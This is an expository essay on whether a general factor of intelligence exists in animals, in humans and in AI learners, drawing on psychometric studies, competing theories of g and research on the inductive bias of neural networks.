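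Results conflict on whether chimpanzees have a general factor of intelligence. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children 15 tests of how they understood space, quantity, causes and social situations. They needed two factors to describe the chimpanzees' scores and three to describe the children's, and found no general factor in either group. William Hopkins and colleagues later gave 99 chimpanzees 13 tests from a similar set and did find a general factor. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in that factor, and the results held up when 86 of the animals took the tests again two years later.

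Burkart and colleagues attribute the conflict partly to statistics, since Herrmann's team sorted the tests into types before the analysis and Hopkins's team didn't. Herrmann's team also found no general factor in children, which makes their study hard to interpret. If their methods could miss the factor that psychologists normally find in people, they could also have missed one in chimpanzees.

Animals' scores on different mental tests are only weakly correlated. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of tests. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287, which means that an animal's score on one test accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation on another. They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals, and warn that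 factor methods can produce spurious results when misused.

An average correlation of 0.185 is still compatible with the percentages from mice. If six tests all correlate at 0.185, the first factor in the usual method accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.185)/6 of the variation, or 32 per cent. It would account for 17 per cent even if the tests were completely unrelated, so the percentages make the common element look larger than the correlations do.

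In birds, the first factor can account for a sizeable share of the variation in test scores even when the evidence for a general ability is weak. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave wild magpies four tests. None of the six correlations between the tests was statistically significant, but the first factor accounted for 41 per cent of the variation. It would account for at least 25 per cent even if the four tests were unrelated. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, the first factor in pheasants accounted for 35 per cent, but birds that scored higher on it tended to be worse at telling visual patterns apart.

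The pheasants provide little evidence for a general factor, and hardly any more for trade-offs between abilities. Of the six correlations among their abilities, four were positive and two were negative, at −0.17 and −0.16. The average was only 0.03. Each negative correlation had a standard error of at least 0.12, so both could easily be due to chance.

Many studies are too small to settle the question. With 20 animals, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* cites three earlier searches for a general factor, which typically used fewer than 20 animals. Each search had 15 correlations, of which 8, 6 and 12, respectively, were below 0.25.

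Single test scores are also unreliable, which lowers the correlations. An animal may do badly because it is frightened, full or looking the wrong way. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix, Chow and colleagues, 2018) examined 44 studies of 25 species and found average repeatabilities between 0.15 and 0.28. Repeatability here is roughly the correlation between animals' scores on two occasions. If two tests measured exactly the same ability, and each had a repeatability of 0.28, their scores would still correlate at only 0.28. Studies that average over many trials can find higher correlations. But a correlation of 0.185 could come from abilities that are much more closely related than that.

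Recent studies haven't ended the disagreement. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in pigeons, which researchers often test in the same ways as primates. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* finds a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until researchers show that it predicts something else.

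Positive correlations between test scores are more common than negative ones in this research, whereas we would expect the reverse if mental abilities mainly competed. But the positive correlations are small enough that an animal that scores well on one test will often score poorly on the next. Many pairs of mice or magpies would therefore be impossible to rank without deciding how much weight to give each test.

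### Differences between species

A general factor within a species is no basis for ranking that species against another. Suppose that squirrels with a better memory for acorns also solve more puzzles, and the same is true of apes. Both species then have a general factor. But squirrels could still remember acorns better than apes do while apes solve more puzzles, so neither species would be better at both.

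Biologists therefore also look for a general factor, which Burkart and colleagues call G, in the average performance of different species. Robert Deaner and colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of laboratory test for 24 groups of primates. One factor predicted 85 per cent of the rankings correctly, with the great apes at the top. Simon Reader and colleagues instead counted published reports of 62 primate species inventing new behaviour, learning from each other, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving each other. One factor accounted for 65 per cent of the variation, and it agreed with Deaner's. Both factors correlated with brain size.

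These results are the closest that animal research comes to the single line drawn by Yudkowsky and Bostrom. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that every species is equally intelligent in its own way, because if all primates were specialists with balanced strengths and weaknesses, we would not expect the same species to keep doing better on such different tests.

The result depends, though, on which species and abilities the researchers include. Burkart and colleagues point out that a factor accounts for more of the variation when the sample ranges from great apes to lemurs than when all the species are similar. Adding a weak fourth agent to the example with A, B and C has the same effect.

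People already regard all five of Reader's behaviours as clever, and none of them is memory for stored food. Birds that hide food can have excellent spatial memory, but according to Burkart and colleagues, specialised abilities like this typically don't help with other problems. Adding enough tests of such abilities could change the order of species. Deaner and Reader compared only primates, and it would be harder still to find a fair set of tests for an ape, an octopus and a honeybee.

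Close relatives are much harder to rank. In *A Modular Mind?*, the results of 99 apes and monkeys from seven species on 17 tasks didn't fit a general factor. The paper also cites a comparison of macaques and baboons that found differences in particular abilities rather than a general difference. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, four tasks split into two factors. The three tasks that involved waiting for a reward, remembering and relearning formed one factor. The other factor consisted of a single task, which tested whether lemurs would keep searching a place where they had previously found food after seeing the food move elsewhere.

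Burkart and colleagues suggest that specialisations are easier to see when species have similar general ability. For example, chimpanzees and orangutans are keener than gorillas and bonobos to pull food out of awkward places, which would help them in some tests but not others. Individual scores are also noisier than species averages. If this explanation is right, a single ranking is roughly accurate for primates that differ widely in general ability, but not for those with similar ability. Yudkowsky's informal ranking of predictors has the same limitation.

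One can accept all these correlations and still deny that they reveal a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, reply to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait". Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, make a similar point and have doubts about ranking species by ability at all. A species that gained several separate skills one after another would do better on many tests, even if no single ability explained them. Burkart and colleagues think this is unlikely, because it wouldn't explain why G is related to brain size. The cause of the correlations matters less for ranking, because a species with more skills than another and no fewer of any kind dominates it however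 those skills arose.

### Limits on bodies and limits on minds

Evolution gives us reason to expect trade-offs even where experiments haven't found them. Mice with extra copies of certain brain receptors have better memories, so a small genetic change can improve memory. If better memory were purely an advantage, natural selection should already have produced it, and the fact that it hasn't suggests a hidden disadvantage.

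The argument is reasonable, but the drawback need not be mental. An adult human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest, and a child's can use up to 65 per cent, so a larger one would be dangerous when food was scarce. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which has to be narrow enough for walking upright. Selection favours an ability only if it leads to more surviving offspring, and better mental performance sometimes doesn't. *The quick are the dead* reports that pheasants released into the wild lived longer if they had been slow to give up a learned association. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports that wild birds with better general performance raised fewer young to the point of leaving the nest.

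A machine doesn't have to be born, grow up on scarce food or raise young. Its designers can give it more energy than any animal could find, and they can keep improvements that wouldn't have helped an animal leave more offspring. Hoel's imaginary organism that is fittest in every environment fails mostly because of the limits of bodies. The flies and guppies are subject to the same kind of limit, so what they lost in evolving better learning doesn't show that every possible mind would have to make the same trade-offs.

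Some of the trade-offs Del Giudice and Crespi describe are more general, because they follow from mathematics instead of biology. The more strongly a thermostat responds to changes in a room's temperature, the better it cancels slow changes, such as those between day and night, but the more it amplifies fast ones, such as those from a heater that someone keeps switching on and off. For controllers of this type, the benefit and the loss are exactly equal. This is true whatever the controller is made of, so it would limit an artificial brain that worked this way as much as a natural one.

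## Human test scores and the general factor

In people, as in many other animals, scores on different mental tests tend to correlate positively. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) describes it as perhaps the most replicated result in psychology. But it could have several causes, some of which involve no general ability.

### From correlations to a factor

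The idea of a general factor, g, goes back to Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Spearman tested how finely people could tell apart sounds, lights and weights, and compared the results with estimates of their intelligence. Some of them were pupils at a village school and others went to a "high class school". To explain why such different measures went together, Spearman treated each score as the sum of two parts:

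score on test i = λᵢ × g + a part specific to test i.

If all the scores and g are standardized, λᵢ is the correlation between test i and g, which psychologists call the test's loading. When the specific parts are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

Suppose vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 on g, arithmetic 0.7 and map reading 0.6. Vocabulary then correlates with arithmetic at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and with map reading at 0.48, while arithmetic correlates with map reading at 0.42. The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores that g accounts for. The shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, so g accounts for about half of the variance overall.

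A psychologist has only the correlations and must work out the loadings from them. The square of the loading for vocabulary is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is again 0.8. Three positive correlations nearly always fit some set of loadings, so three tests can hardly prove Spearman wrong, but four can. If a puzzle test has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the other three at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. We can split the four tests into two pairs in three ways, and the product of the two correlations is 0.168 each time (0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42). If the products differed by more than chance allows, one factor wouldn't be enough to explain the correlations.

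The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2007) writes in *g, a Statistical Myth* that Spearman's own data came close to passing tests like this, but that later and larger collections failed them. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly than g alone would allow. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed replacing g with several unrelated abilities, but those turned out to correlate too. Most psychologists now use a hierarchy in which similar tests are grouped into broad abilities, such as verbal or spatial ability, and g describes what the broad abilities have in common.

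The share of the variance that g accounts for, typically 40 to 60 per cent, depends partly on the method. Many researchers report the first principal component, the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of the total variance as possible. In the example with three tests, this component captures 66 per cent of the variance, while g accounts for only 50, because the component also includes some of the variance specific to each test.

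### One factor from different tests

The general factor would be of little interest if every set of tests produced a different one. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) studied 436 adults, most of them twins raised apart or those twins' relatives and partners. Everyone took three batteries, 42 tests in all, which different teams had designed with different ideas about mental ability. The researchers estimated g separately from each battery, and the three estimates correlated with each other at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00.

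The tests themselves varied widely in how closely they were related to g.

| Test | What people had to do | Loading on g | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigrees | Work out relationships from a family tree | 0.85 | 72% |
| Vocabulary | Choose a word with the same meaning | 0.82 | 67% |
| Numerical ability | Calculate with fractions, decimals and roots | 0.75 | 56% |
| Raven's matrices | Find the figure that continues a pattern | 0.67 | 45% |
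| Mental rotation | Recognise a solid object after a turn | 0.48 | 23% |
| Lines and dots | Trace a path through a grid | 0.31 | 10% |

Johnson and colleagues stress that people also differ reliably in ways that g doesn't capture, and that dismissing those differences as noise would be a mistake.

A second study, *Still just 1 g* (2008), repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that included many tests of perception and dexterity. The estimates of g again correlated at 0.95 or more, except when one of them came from a battery of just four similar reasoning tasks, where the correlation fell as low as 0.77. A very narrow set of tests therefore gives a poorer measure of g.

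Most of these people lived in rich Western countries. *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations* (Warne and Burningham, 2019) therefore reanalysed data that other researchers had collected in Latin America, sub-Saharan Africa and Asia. The data covered 50,103 people in 97 samples, Warne reports in *Is Intelligence Just A Western Concept?* (2025), published by RIOT IQ, a company that sells intelligence tests. A single factor emerged immediately in 71 samples. Another 23 first yielded several factors, which shared a general factor. According to the British Psychological Society, the first factor accounted for almost half of the variance on average, much as in Western samples.

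Finding a general factor in 94 of the 97 samples mostly confirms that the correlations were positive, since positive correlations are enough to produce such a factor. The result is therefore weaker evidence for a general ability than 94 separate confirmations would be. In a passage reproduced on the annotation website Hypothesis (2019), Warne and Burningham say that their study provides no information about the societies' relative levels of ability, because a test may work differently in different cultures.

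### What positive correlations do for a ranking

The choice of weights matters much less when test scores are positively correlated. Johnson and colleagues cite a 1938 theorem by Samuel Wilks. If we combine many positively correlated tests using two different sets of positive weights, the two totals will correlate almost perfectly.

Suppose ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.5. One examiner counts them equally, and another gives double weight to five of them. Their totals correlate at 0.995. If scores follow a bell curve, the examiners will agree about which of two people ranks higher about 97% of the time. Even if one examiner counts only the first five tests and the other only the last five, they will agree about 81% of the time.

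Dominance is still rare. If we pick two people at random, the chance that one beats the other on all ten tests is 2 in 11, or about 18 per cent. It would be 0.2 per cent if the tests were unrelated, so the general factor makes a large difference. But with 42 tests the chance falls to less than 5 per cent. Human scores therefore support ranking people by a weighted average much better than they support the claim that one person is usually better than another at everything. People with different priorities will mostly agree on such a ranking.

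### School, work and the case against many intelligences

*Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, a reply to Shalizi by the pseudonymous blogger Dalliard, collects evidence that the ranking also predicts performance outside the tests. In a large study published in 2007, the psychologist Ian Deary and colleagues measured g in British children at age 11 and compared it with their results in 25 school examinations about five years later. Differences in g accounted for 59 per cent of the differences in mathematics results, between 40 and 50 per cent in English and foreign languages, and 18 per cent in art and design. Verbal ability accounted for a further 2.2 per cent on average, after allowing for g.

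Studies of the US Air Force found that general ability was the best predictor of success in training and on the job in every specialty, and that tests tailored to a specialty added little or nothing to the prediction.

The size of the effect at work is less certain. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general mental ability correlates with job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in 2022, arguing that earlier researchers had overcorrected for employers having already turned away many low scorers. Specific abilities may also matter more than the Air Force results suggest. *Specific cognitive skills rival general intelligence in predicting socioeconomic success* (Dolan, 2026) reports new research in which these abilities were at least a third as important as g for people's income, education and careers.

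Defenders of g accept that people have special talents but deny that these amount to several independent intelligences. Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender, called g the "active ingredient" of intelligence tests because so much of their predictive power depends on it. Linda Gottfredson argued in 1997 that g is essentially the ability to deal with complexity. Work of every kind involves complexity, which on this view explains why one ability helps people learn a trade, follow a doctor's instructions and plan a budget.

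Defenders also point out that many attempts to measure independent abilities ended up measuring correlated ones. J. P. Guilford proposed as many as 160 abilities and reported in 1964 that up to a quarter of the correlations between tests were indistinguishable from zero. But his subjects were mostly university students, who differ less in general ability than the wider population. When another psychologist corrected for this and similar distortions, all the correlations became positive.

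Robert Sternberg devised tests of analytic, creative and practical intelligence, and people who did well on one kind tended to do well on the others. Researchers who regarded g as a statistical artefact created the 1989 Woodcock-Johnson battery, but its 29 tests all correlated positively, with correlations from 0.05 to 0.73. A later analysis found that g accounted for more of the tests' shared variance than nine narrower factors combined.

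Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences includes a "bodily-kinesthetic" kind that dancers and athletes have in abundance. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* objects that this merely redefines intelligence to include talents with little intellectual content. The objection is fair, but it implies that g covers only a certain kind of task. A correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic scores cannot refute someone who thinks a measure of human ability should include dancing.

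### Is g a thing in the head?

In his 1981 book *The Mismeasure of Man*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould accused Spearman's followers of reification, or treating an abstraction as if it were a thing. His argument is partly mathematical. Factors are like the axes of a graph, and we can rotate the axes without changing the data.

Suppose two verbal tests correlate at 0.64, as do two spatial tests, while each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.32. We can describe these correlations with a general factor, on which all four tests have a loading of 0.69, and a second factor that contrasts verbal with spatial skill. But if we rotate both axes by 45 degrees, we get a mainly verbal factor and a mainly spatial one, which reproduce the correlations just as exactly without a general factor. Gould concluded that g can't be a real entity if its existence depends on the choice of axes.

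The usual reply is that rotating the axes hides what the tests share but doesn't remove it. Each verbal test still has a loading of 0.21 on the "spatial" factor. If verbal tests are made to depend only on a verbal factor and spatial tests only on a spatial one, the two factors have to correlate at 0.5. In a hierarchical model, g describes that correlation. Thurstone eventually accepted a general factor for this reason.

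The reply justifies using g to describe the data, but it doesn't establish that g is a thing, and Jensen didn't say that it was. According to Kovacs and Conway, Jensen wrote that g is "not a mental or cognitive process". He explained that we could discover a process by observing one person, but a factor only by comparing several. Jensen thought that g reflected some quality that affects all mental work, such as the speed of mental operations. Researchers have found candidates, but none that accounts for most of g. One promising candidate, the condition of the brain's long-distance wiring, explains about 10 per cent of the differences in g.

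Kovacs and Conway illustrate the distinction with two statements about a man called John. The first is that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably also do better at rotating shapes in his mind. Test scores support this prediction. The second is that John uses the same general ability for both tasks. Comparisons between people can't confirm this explanation, because John might be using two separate abilities that tend to go together.

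### Does algebra guarantee a general factor?

Shalizi goes further than Gould and argues that the discovery of g was inevitable. If a set of variables all correlate positively with one another, the first factor must, as a matter of algebra, correlate positively with all of them. In one of Shalizi's examples, larger cars tend to be heavier, wider and more powerful, so factor analysis finds a first factor of bigness, but nobody thinks that bigness causes an engine's horsepower.

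The apparent strength of the general factor, g, also proves little. Shalizi randomly generated positive correlations among five imaginary tests a thousand times. On average, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variance, about as much as g accounts for in real tests.

Algebra doesn't explain why the correlations are positive in the first place. Shalizi suggests that test designers make them so, since a new test that didn't correlate with existing ones would hardly be accepted as an intelligence test. *Is Psychometric g a Myth?* answers that designers who rejected g got positive correlations anyway. In the data that Johnson and colleagues used, all 861 correlations among the 42 tests are positive, including those between batteries whose designers had no reason to make them agree. Jean Piaget's tasks are another example. Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, wasn't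 interested in ranking children. Yet when 150 children did 27 such tasks, all the tasks had loadings on a common factor, from 0.32 to 0.80, and the total correlated closely with an ordinary intelligence test. (The sample included extra children with mild intellectual disabilities, which made the correlations somewhat larger.)

Dalliard's reply is convincing about where the correlations come from, and Shalizi's suggestion about test design looks wrong. But Shalizi's main claim still holds. A general factor would appear whether the scores had one cause or many, so its existence is poor evidence for a single cause. Dalliard argues well that this doesn't rule out g, since a person's height is the sum of the lengths of many bones and we can still rank people by height.

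### Three accounts without a single cause

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed in the 1910s how independent causes could produce a general factor. In Thomson's account, the mind has many small processes, and each test draws on a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

For example, suppose people vary in nine unrelated, equally important processes, and each of three tests uses five of them, with every pair of tests sharing two. Any two tests then correlate at 2/5, or 0.4. A single factor with a loading of 0.63 on each test reproduces these correlations exactly, even though no process is used in all three tests.

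Shalizi simulated a larger version with 11 tests, 1,000 imaginary people and 2,766 independent abilities. In one run, a single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variance, and the scores easily passed a standard check for whether one factor was enough. The average share over a thousand repetitions was 29 per cent.

Dalliard argues that if Thomson were right, different batteries would produce different general factors, contrary to what Johnson and colleagues found. But this doesn't follow if all tests draw at random on the same pool of processes. If each test uses a random half of 1,000 processes, any two tests will correlate at about 0.5, whether or not they belong to the same battery, so the general factors from two batteries will match almost perfectly.

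Mutualism is a different explanation, in which abilities start out unrelated and help each other grow. For example, a child with a good vocabulary can follow more explanations, and a child who reasons well can work out what new words mean. *A dynamical model of general intelligence* (van der Maas et al., 2006) showed that such helpful interactions during development are enough to produce a positive manifold.

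In a version with only two abilities, each one ends up at

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁,

where K₁ and K₂ are the levels that the abilities would reach separately and m is how much each helps the other. If K₁ and K₂ are unrelated across people and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2m / (1 + m²). With m at 0.3, that is 0.55.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory resembles Thomson's account but is more specific about which processes overlap. Any test item needs some processes specific to its domain, such as verbal or spatial ones, and some executive processes, which keep a goal in mind, direct attention and filter out distractions. Scores correlate across domains because many tests need executive processes. However, *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* explains that no single process is involved in every item on every test.

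Kovacs and Conway also assume that strength in one kind of process can't make up for weakness in another. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = P(executive demands met) × P(specific demands met).

Two people might both meet the specific demands of 90 per cent of verbal items and 60 per cent of spatial items. If the first meets the executive demands 95 per cent of the time, they get about 86 per cent of the verbal items and 57 per cent of the spatial items right. If the second meets them half the time, they score 45 and 30 per cent. The gap between verbal and spatial scores is 29 points for the first person but only 15 for the second, because the second fails the executive demands of half the items of both kinds. This could explain why g accounts for more of the variance among people of low ability than among people of high ability, as Spearman noticed in the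 1920s.

Experiments on "goal neglect" provide some independent evidence for the bottleneck. John Duncan and colleagues asked people to read out letters from one side of a screen and to switch sides when they saw a certain sign. Some people never switched, although they could repeat the instruction correctly afterwards. Nearly everyone who scored below 85 on a reasoning test made this mistake, but hardly anyone who scored above 100 did.

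In both mutualism and process overlap theory, g is a result of the correlations between test scores rather than their cause. Kovacs and Conway compare g to general health or socioeconomic status, which summarise several conditions without producing them.

### What would tell the accounts apart

Researchers can't tell which of these accounts is right from test scores alone. Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that no statistical method can distinguish Thomson's model from a single general factor, since both can produce the same correlations. Researchers have therefore turned to evidence from brain damage, child development and direct measurements of mental processes.

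Injury to one part of the brain can ruin someone's spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence that people don't use one general ability for both. Jensen used similar cases against Thomson's view that tests correlate because they share many processes. If that were so, an injury that wrecks performance on one test should also damage performance on a test that correlates with it. Jensen instead compared the abilities to two electric motors that run off the same battery. Both motors slow as the battery runs down, but either can break without affecting the other. The injuries fit this comparison well, but they don't show what the battery stands for.

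Jensen had other objections to Thomson, which *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* also describes. Repeating digits forwards and backwards must use many of the same processes, yet the two often correlate only modestly. Jensen also found it puzzling that Raven's matrices, which require almost no knowledge, tend to have the highest loadings. This may not be a real puzzle, because in the data from Johnson and colleagues, Raven's matrices had a lower loading than any of the three vocabulary tests, though people took the matrices without a time limit and saw them on slides. The high loadings of vocabulary are a problem for other theories, however, because choosing a synonym seems to demand little reasoning or attention. To deal with this, *More than "just 1 g"?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) proposes two general factors, one that causes test performance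 and one that only results from it.

Tracking children as they develop should be the best test of mutualism. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (Gignac, 2014) points out that if abilities start out unrelated and then strengthen each other, the general factor should emerge gradually as children grow up. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey, 2025) followed 17,979 American children and found that loadings on the general factor stayed about the same over time, while most loadings on factors for particular subjects rose. This is evidence against a general factor that keeps growing through the school years, but the abilities could have strengthened each other earlier.

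Other studies test whether children who are ahead in one skill later make faster progress in another. Hofman (2024) compared several models of learning over a school year, using data from about 12,000 pupils learning to count and add and about 12,000 others learning to multiply and divide. Hofman concluded that the skills helped each other in ways that a general factor wouldn't predict. But counting and addition are so closely related that this is little evidence that skills as different as vocabulary and map reading help each other. A 2026 study of 160 Chinese schoolchildren reported that reasoning and the ability to learn associations strengthened each other. A reanalysis published the same year, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, found that the data didn't show whether they did.

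Process overlap theory holds that different executive processes link different pairs of tests. Its central prediction is that each process should explain some correlations better than others. Troche and colleagues (2021) measured decision speed and two kinds of attention. All three helped explain what the tests had in common as a group, but, contrary to the prediction, none explained the links between particular tests. They add that other processes might still behave as the theory predicts.

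The newest evidence on whether g operates inside individual children comes from four studies of Greek-speaking children in *Beyond Structure and Change* (Demetriou, Spanoudis and colleagues, 2026). The pattern of differences between children was very stable but had little to do with how any one child developed. Some of the longer series came partly from a statistical model, but one study tested real children three times, a year apart. The children who improved across many tasks in the first year were not the ones who did so in the second. If quickness to learn were a fixed general trait, we would expect the same children to improve most each year. So a general factor in performance doesn't guarantee that there is one in adaptability.

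Researchers have not settled on one account of the general factor, and several could be partly true. The uncertainty matters a great deal to anyone who wants to understand or improve the mind. It matters less for ranking people, because every account predicts the positive correlations that make the ranking stable.

### How trade-offs can hide behind a general factor

Abilities can be positively correlated across people even if every gain in one ability means a loss in another. Biologists found a similar pattern in how animals divide food between survival and reproduction. An animal that uses more food for eggs has less left for itself, yet the animals with the most eggs are often also the healthiest. In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained this with a model in which individuals differ both in how much of a resource they acquire and in how they divide it.

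The same arithmetic works for two mental skills. Suppose four people each divide a limited resource between words and numbers.

| Person | Words | Numbers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Cara | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Dev | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The trade-off is exact at each total, so neither Ben nor Dev can gain a point with numbers without losing one with words. But across all four people, the two skills correlate at 0.43, because Cara and Dev have twice as many points to divide as the other two.

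The general rule involves each person's total, T, and the difference between the two skills, D. If totals are unrelated to differences, as they are here, the correlation is

r = (variance of T − variance of D) / (variance of T + variance of D).

In the example, the variances are 25 and 10, so the correlation is 15/35, or about 0.43. The correlation is positive whenever people vary more in their totals than in how they divide them. If Cara and Dev had totals of 11 instead of 20 and divided them in the same proportions, the correlation would be −0.89.

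In the model, Cara and Dev each beat both Ana and Ben at both skills, but we can't rank Ana against Ben or Cara against Dev without deciding whether words matter more than numbers. We should therefore expect to find specialists when we compare people with similar totals. This is one reason a study of university students may find weaker correlations than a study of the whole population.

Nobody has shown that the human mind divides up a single resource in this way. Practice time is the most obvious candidate, since an hour spent at the piano can't be spent on algebra. But the model shows that a strong general factor can coexist with trade-offs between skills, so finding one doesn't disprove the other.

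### People and other kinds of mind

Kovacs and Conway observe that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but would have no general factor, or g, because there would be nobody left to differ from. The general factor could help rank a newcomer only if the newcomer's abilities were related to one another in the same way as everyone else's.

The general factor within each generation didn't predict how one generation would differ from the next. During the twentieth century, scores on reasoning tests such as Raven's matrices rose by as much as 15 IQ points per generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only two or three points in half a century. If generations differed in the same way as people within one generation do, vocabulary should have risen at least as much as Raven's matrices, because it had a higher loading on the general factor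 in the data from Johnson and colleagues.

We can't assume that the correlations between people's test scores also hold for octopuses or computer programs, which are very different from us. A pocket calculator would get a perfect score in arithmetic and zero in vocabulary. We could infer nothing about its other abilities from its arithmetic score, though we could infer quite a lot about a person's from the same score. Researchers can look for a general factor in other animals, or in the benchmark scores of AI systems, but they have to test those populations directly.

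## What measurements of AI systems show

AI systems are easier to study as a population than people or animals. Researchers can give hundreds of models the same tests and can examine a learner before it has learned anything.

### One learner for many kinds of data

A single learner can do well on every problem people care about without contradicting the no free lunch theorems, provided those problems have something in common and the learner's inductive bias suits it. Micah Goldblum and colleagues looked for evidence of both conditions in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They argue that real data tend to be simple, meaning that short programs can produce them, and that neural networks are biased towards simple data.

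Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, but the combined size of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit. Goldblum and colleagues used ordinary software to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. When they shuffled the data first, which destroys any order, the compressed file was 836.7 megabytes. A collection of recorded speech compressed to 8.36 gigabytes in its original order and 9.69 gigabytes after shuffling. Keeping the original order more than halved the compressed size of the text but reduced that of the speech by only about 14 per cent.

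In supervised learning, the question is whether the correct answers are simple given the inputs. If a model gives an answer a probability of p, we can store that answer in about log₂(1/p) bits. Suppose a data set has 100,000 yes-or-no answers, which normally take 100,000 bits to store. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 90 per cent cuts this to about 15,000 bits. Even if the model and the decompression program add 30,000 bits, the total is less than half the original size.

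Goldblum and colleagues used neural networks to compress the answers in most of the tables they tried and in two sets of small images. They also proved that if the answers were random, a model much smaller than the data would almost certainly do little better than chance.

In one experiment, the researchers trained convolutional networks on tables of data about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements. These networks are designed for pictures, where nearby pixels are related and a cat is still a cat if it moves to the left. The researchers turned each row of a table into an image with one pixel per entry. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special relationship, but the networks still learned to predict new cases well.

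Simplicity seems to explain most of this success. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error in training + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is roughly the complexity of the trained network in bits and n is the number of training examples. If a network compresses to 2,000 bits and has seen 100,000 examples, the gap is at most about 8 percentage points, with 99 per cent confidence. For the image networks, limits of this kind came close to the errors the researchers observed. The experiment shows that a network built for one domain can learn in another, but not that it learns as well there as a method built for tables.

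Language models also favour simple patterns. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. OpenAI's GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas. This preference could have come from GPT-3's training on an enormous amount of human writing, so they also tested versions of the earlier GPT-2 with random settings and no training. Each version produced 100,000 strings of 100 binary digits. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

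| Source of the strings | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The difference between the first two rows is tiny, though far too consistent to be due to chance. More than 99 per cent of the drop from 98.36 to 46.34 came with training. The untrained network does have a bias towards simplicity, as the theorems require of anything that learns, but this test gives little reason to think the bias is strong.

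One learner can also combine the strengths of two. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does well on the small image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while the larger Swin network does better on the much bigger ImageNet. Goldblum and colleagues trained both networks on the CIFAR collections and used publicly available trained versions for ImageNet. They mixed the two networks' predictions, with a penalty for relying on the larger one. The table gives the percentage of images that each classified correctly.

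| Learner | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.76 + 0.08 = 93.84 | 75.16 | 69.78 |
| Swin | 74.71 | 64.20 | 83.58 |
| Mixture | 93.76 | 75.36 | 83.15 |

The mixture scores 0.08 points below GoogLeNet on CIFAR-10, as the sum in the first cell shows, and 0.43 points below Swin on ImageNet. It beats both on CIFAR-100. The mixture doesn't quite dominate either network, but its weaknesses are very small, whereas choosing one network over the other means accepting a large one. Running both networks requires extra computation.

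A program could also use cross-validation to pick a specialized method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that even if it chose from 100 million methods using only 20,000 held-back cases, the chosen method's error on new cases would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back cases.

Image recognition has also moved toward methods with weaker built-in assumptions. Convolutional networks, which have only a few built-in assumptions about images, overtook programs that relied on hand-designed features. Methods with even weaker assumptions have since largely replaced convolutional networks. Ebtekar and colleagues cite the "bitter lesson" of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that building in human ideas about how thinking works doesn't help in the long run.

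Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove such findings hold for all data sets. People usually collect data they expect to be partly predictable, so public collections may be simpler than the world as a whole. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from running some quite simple algorithms.

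### Specialists and general-purpose models

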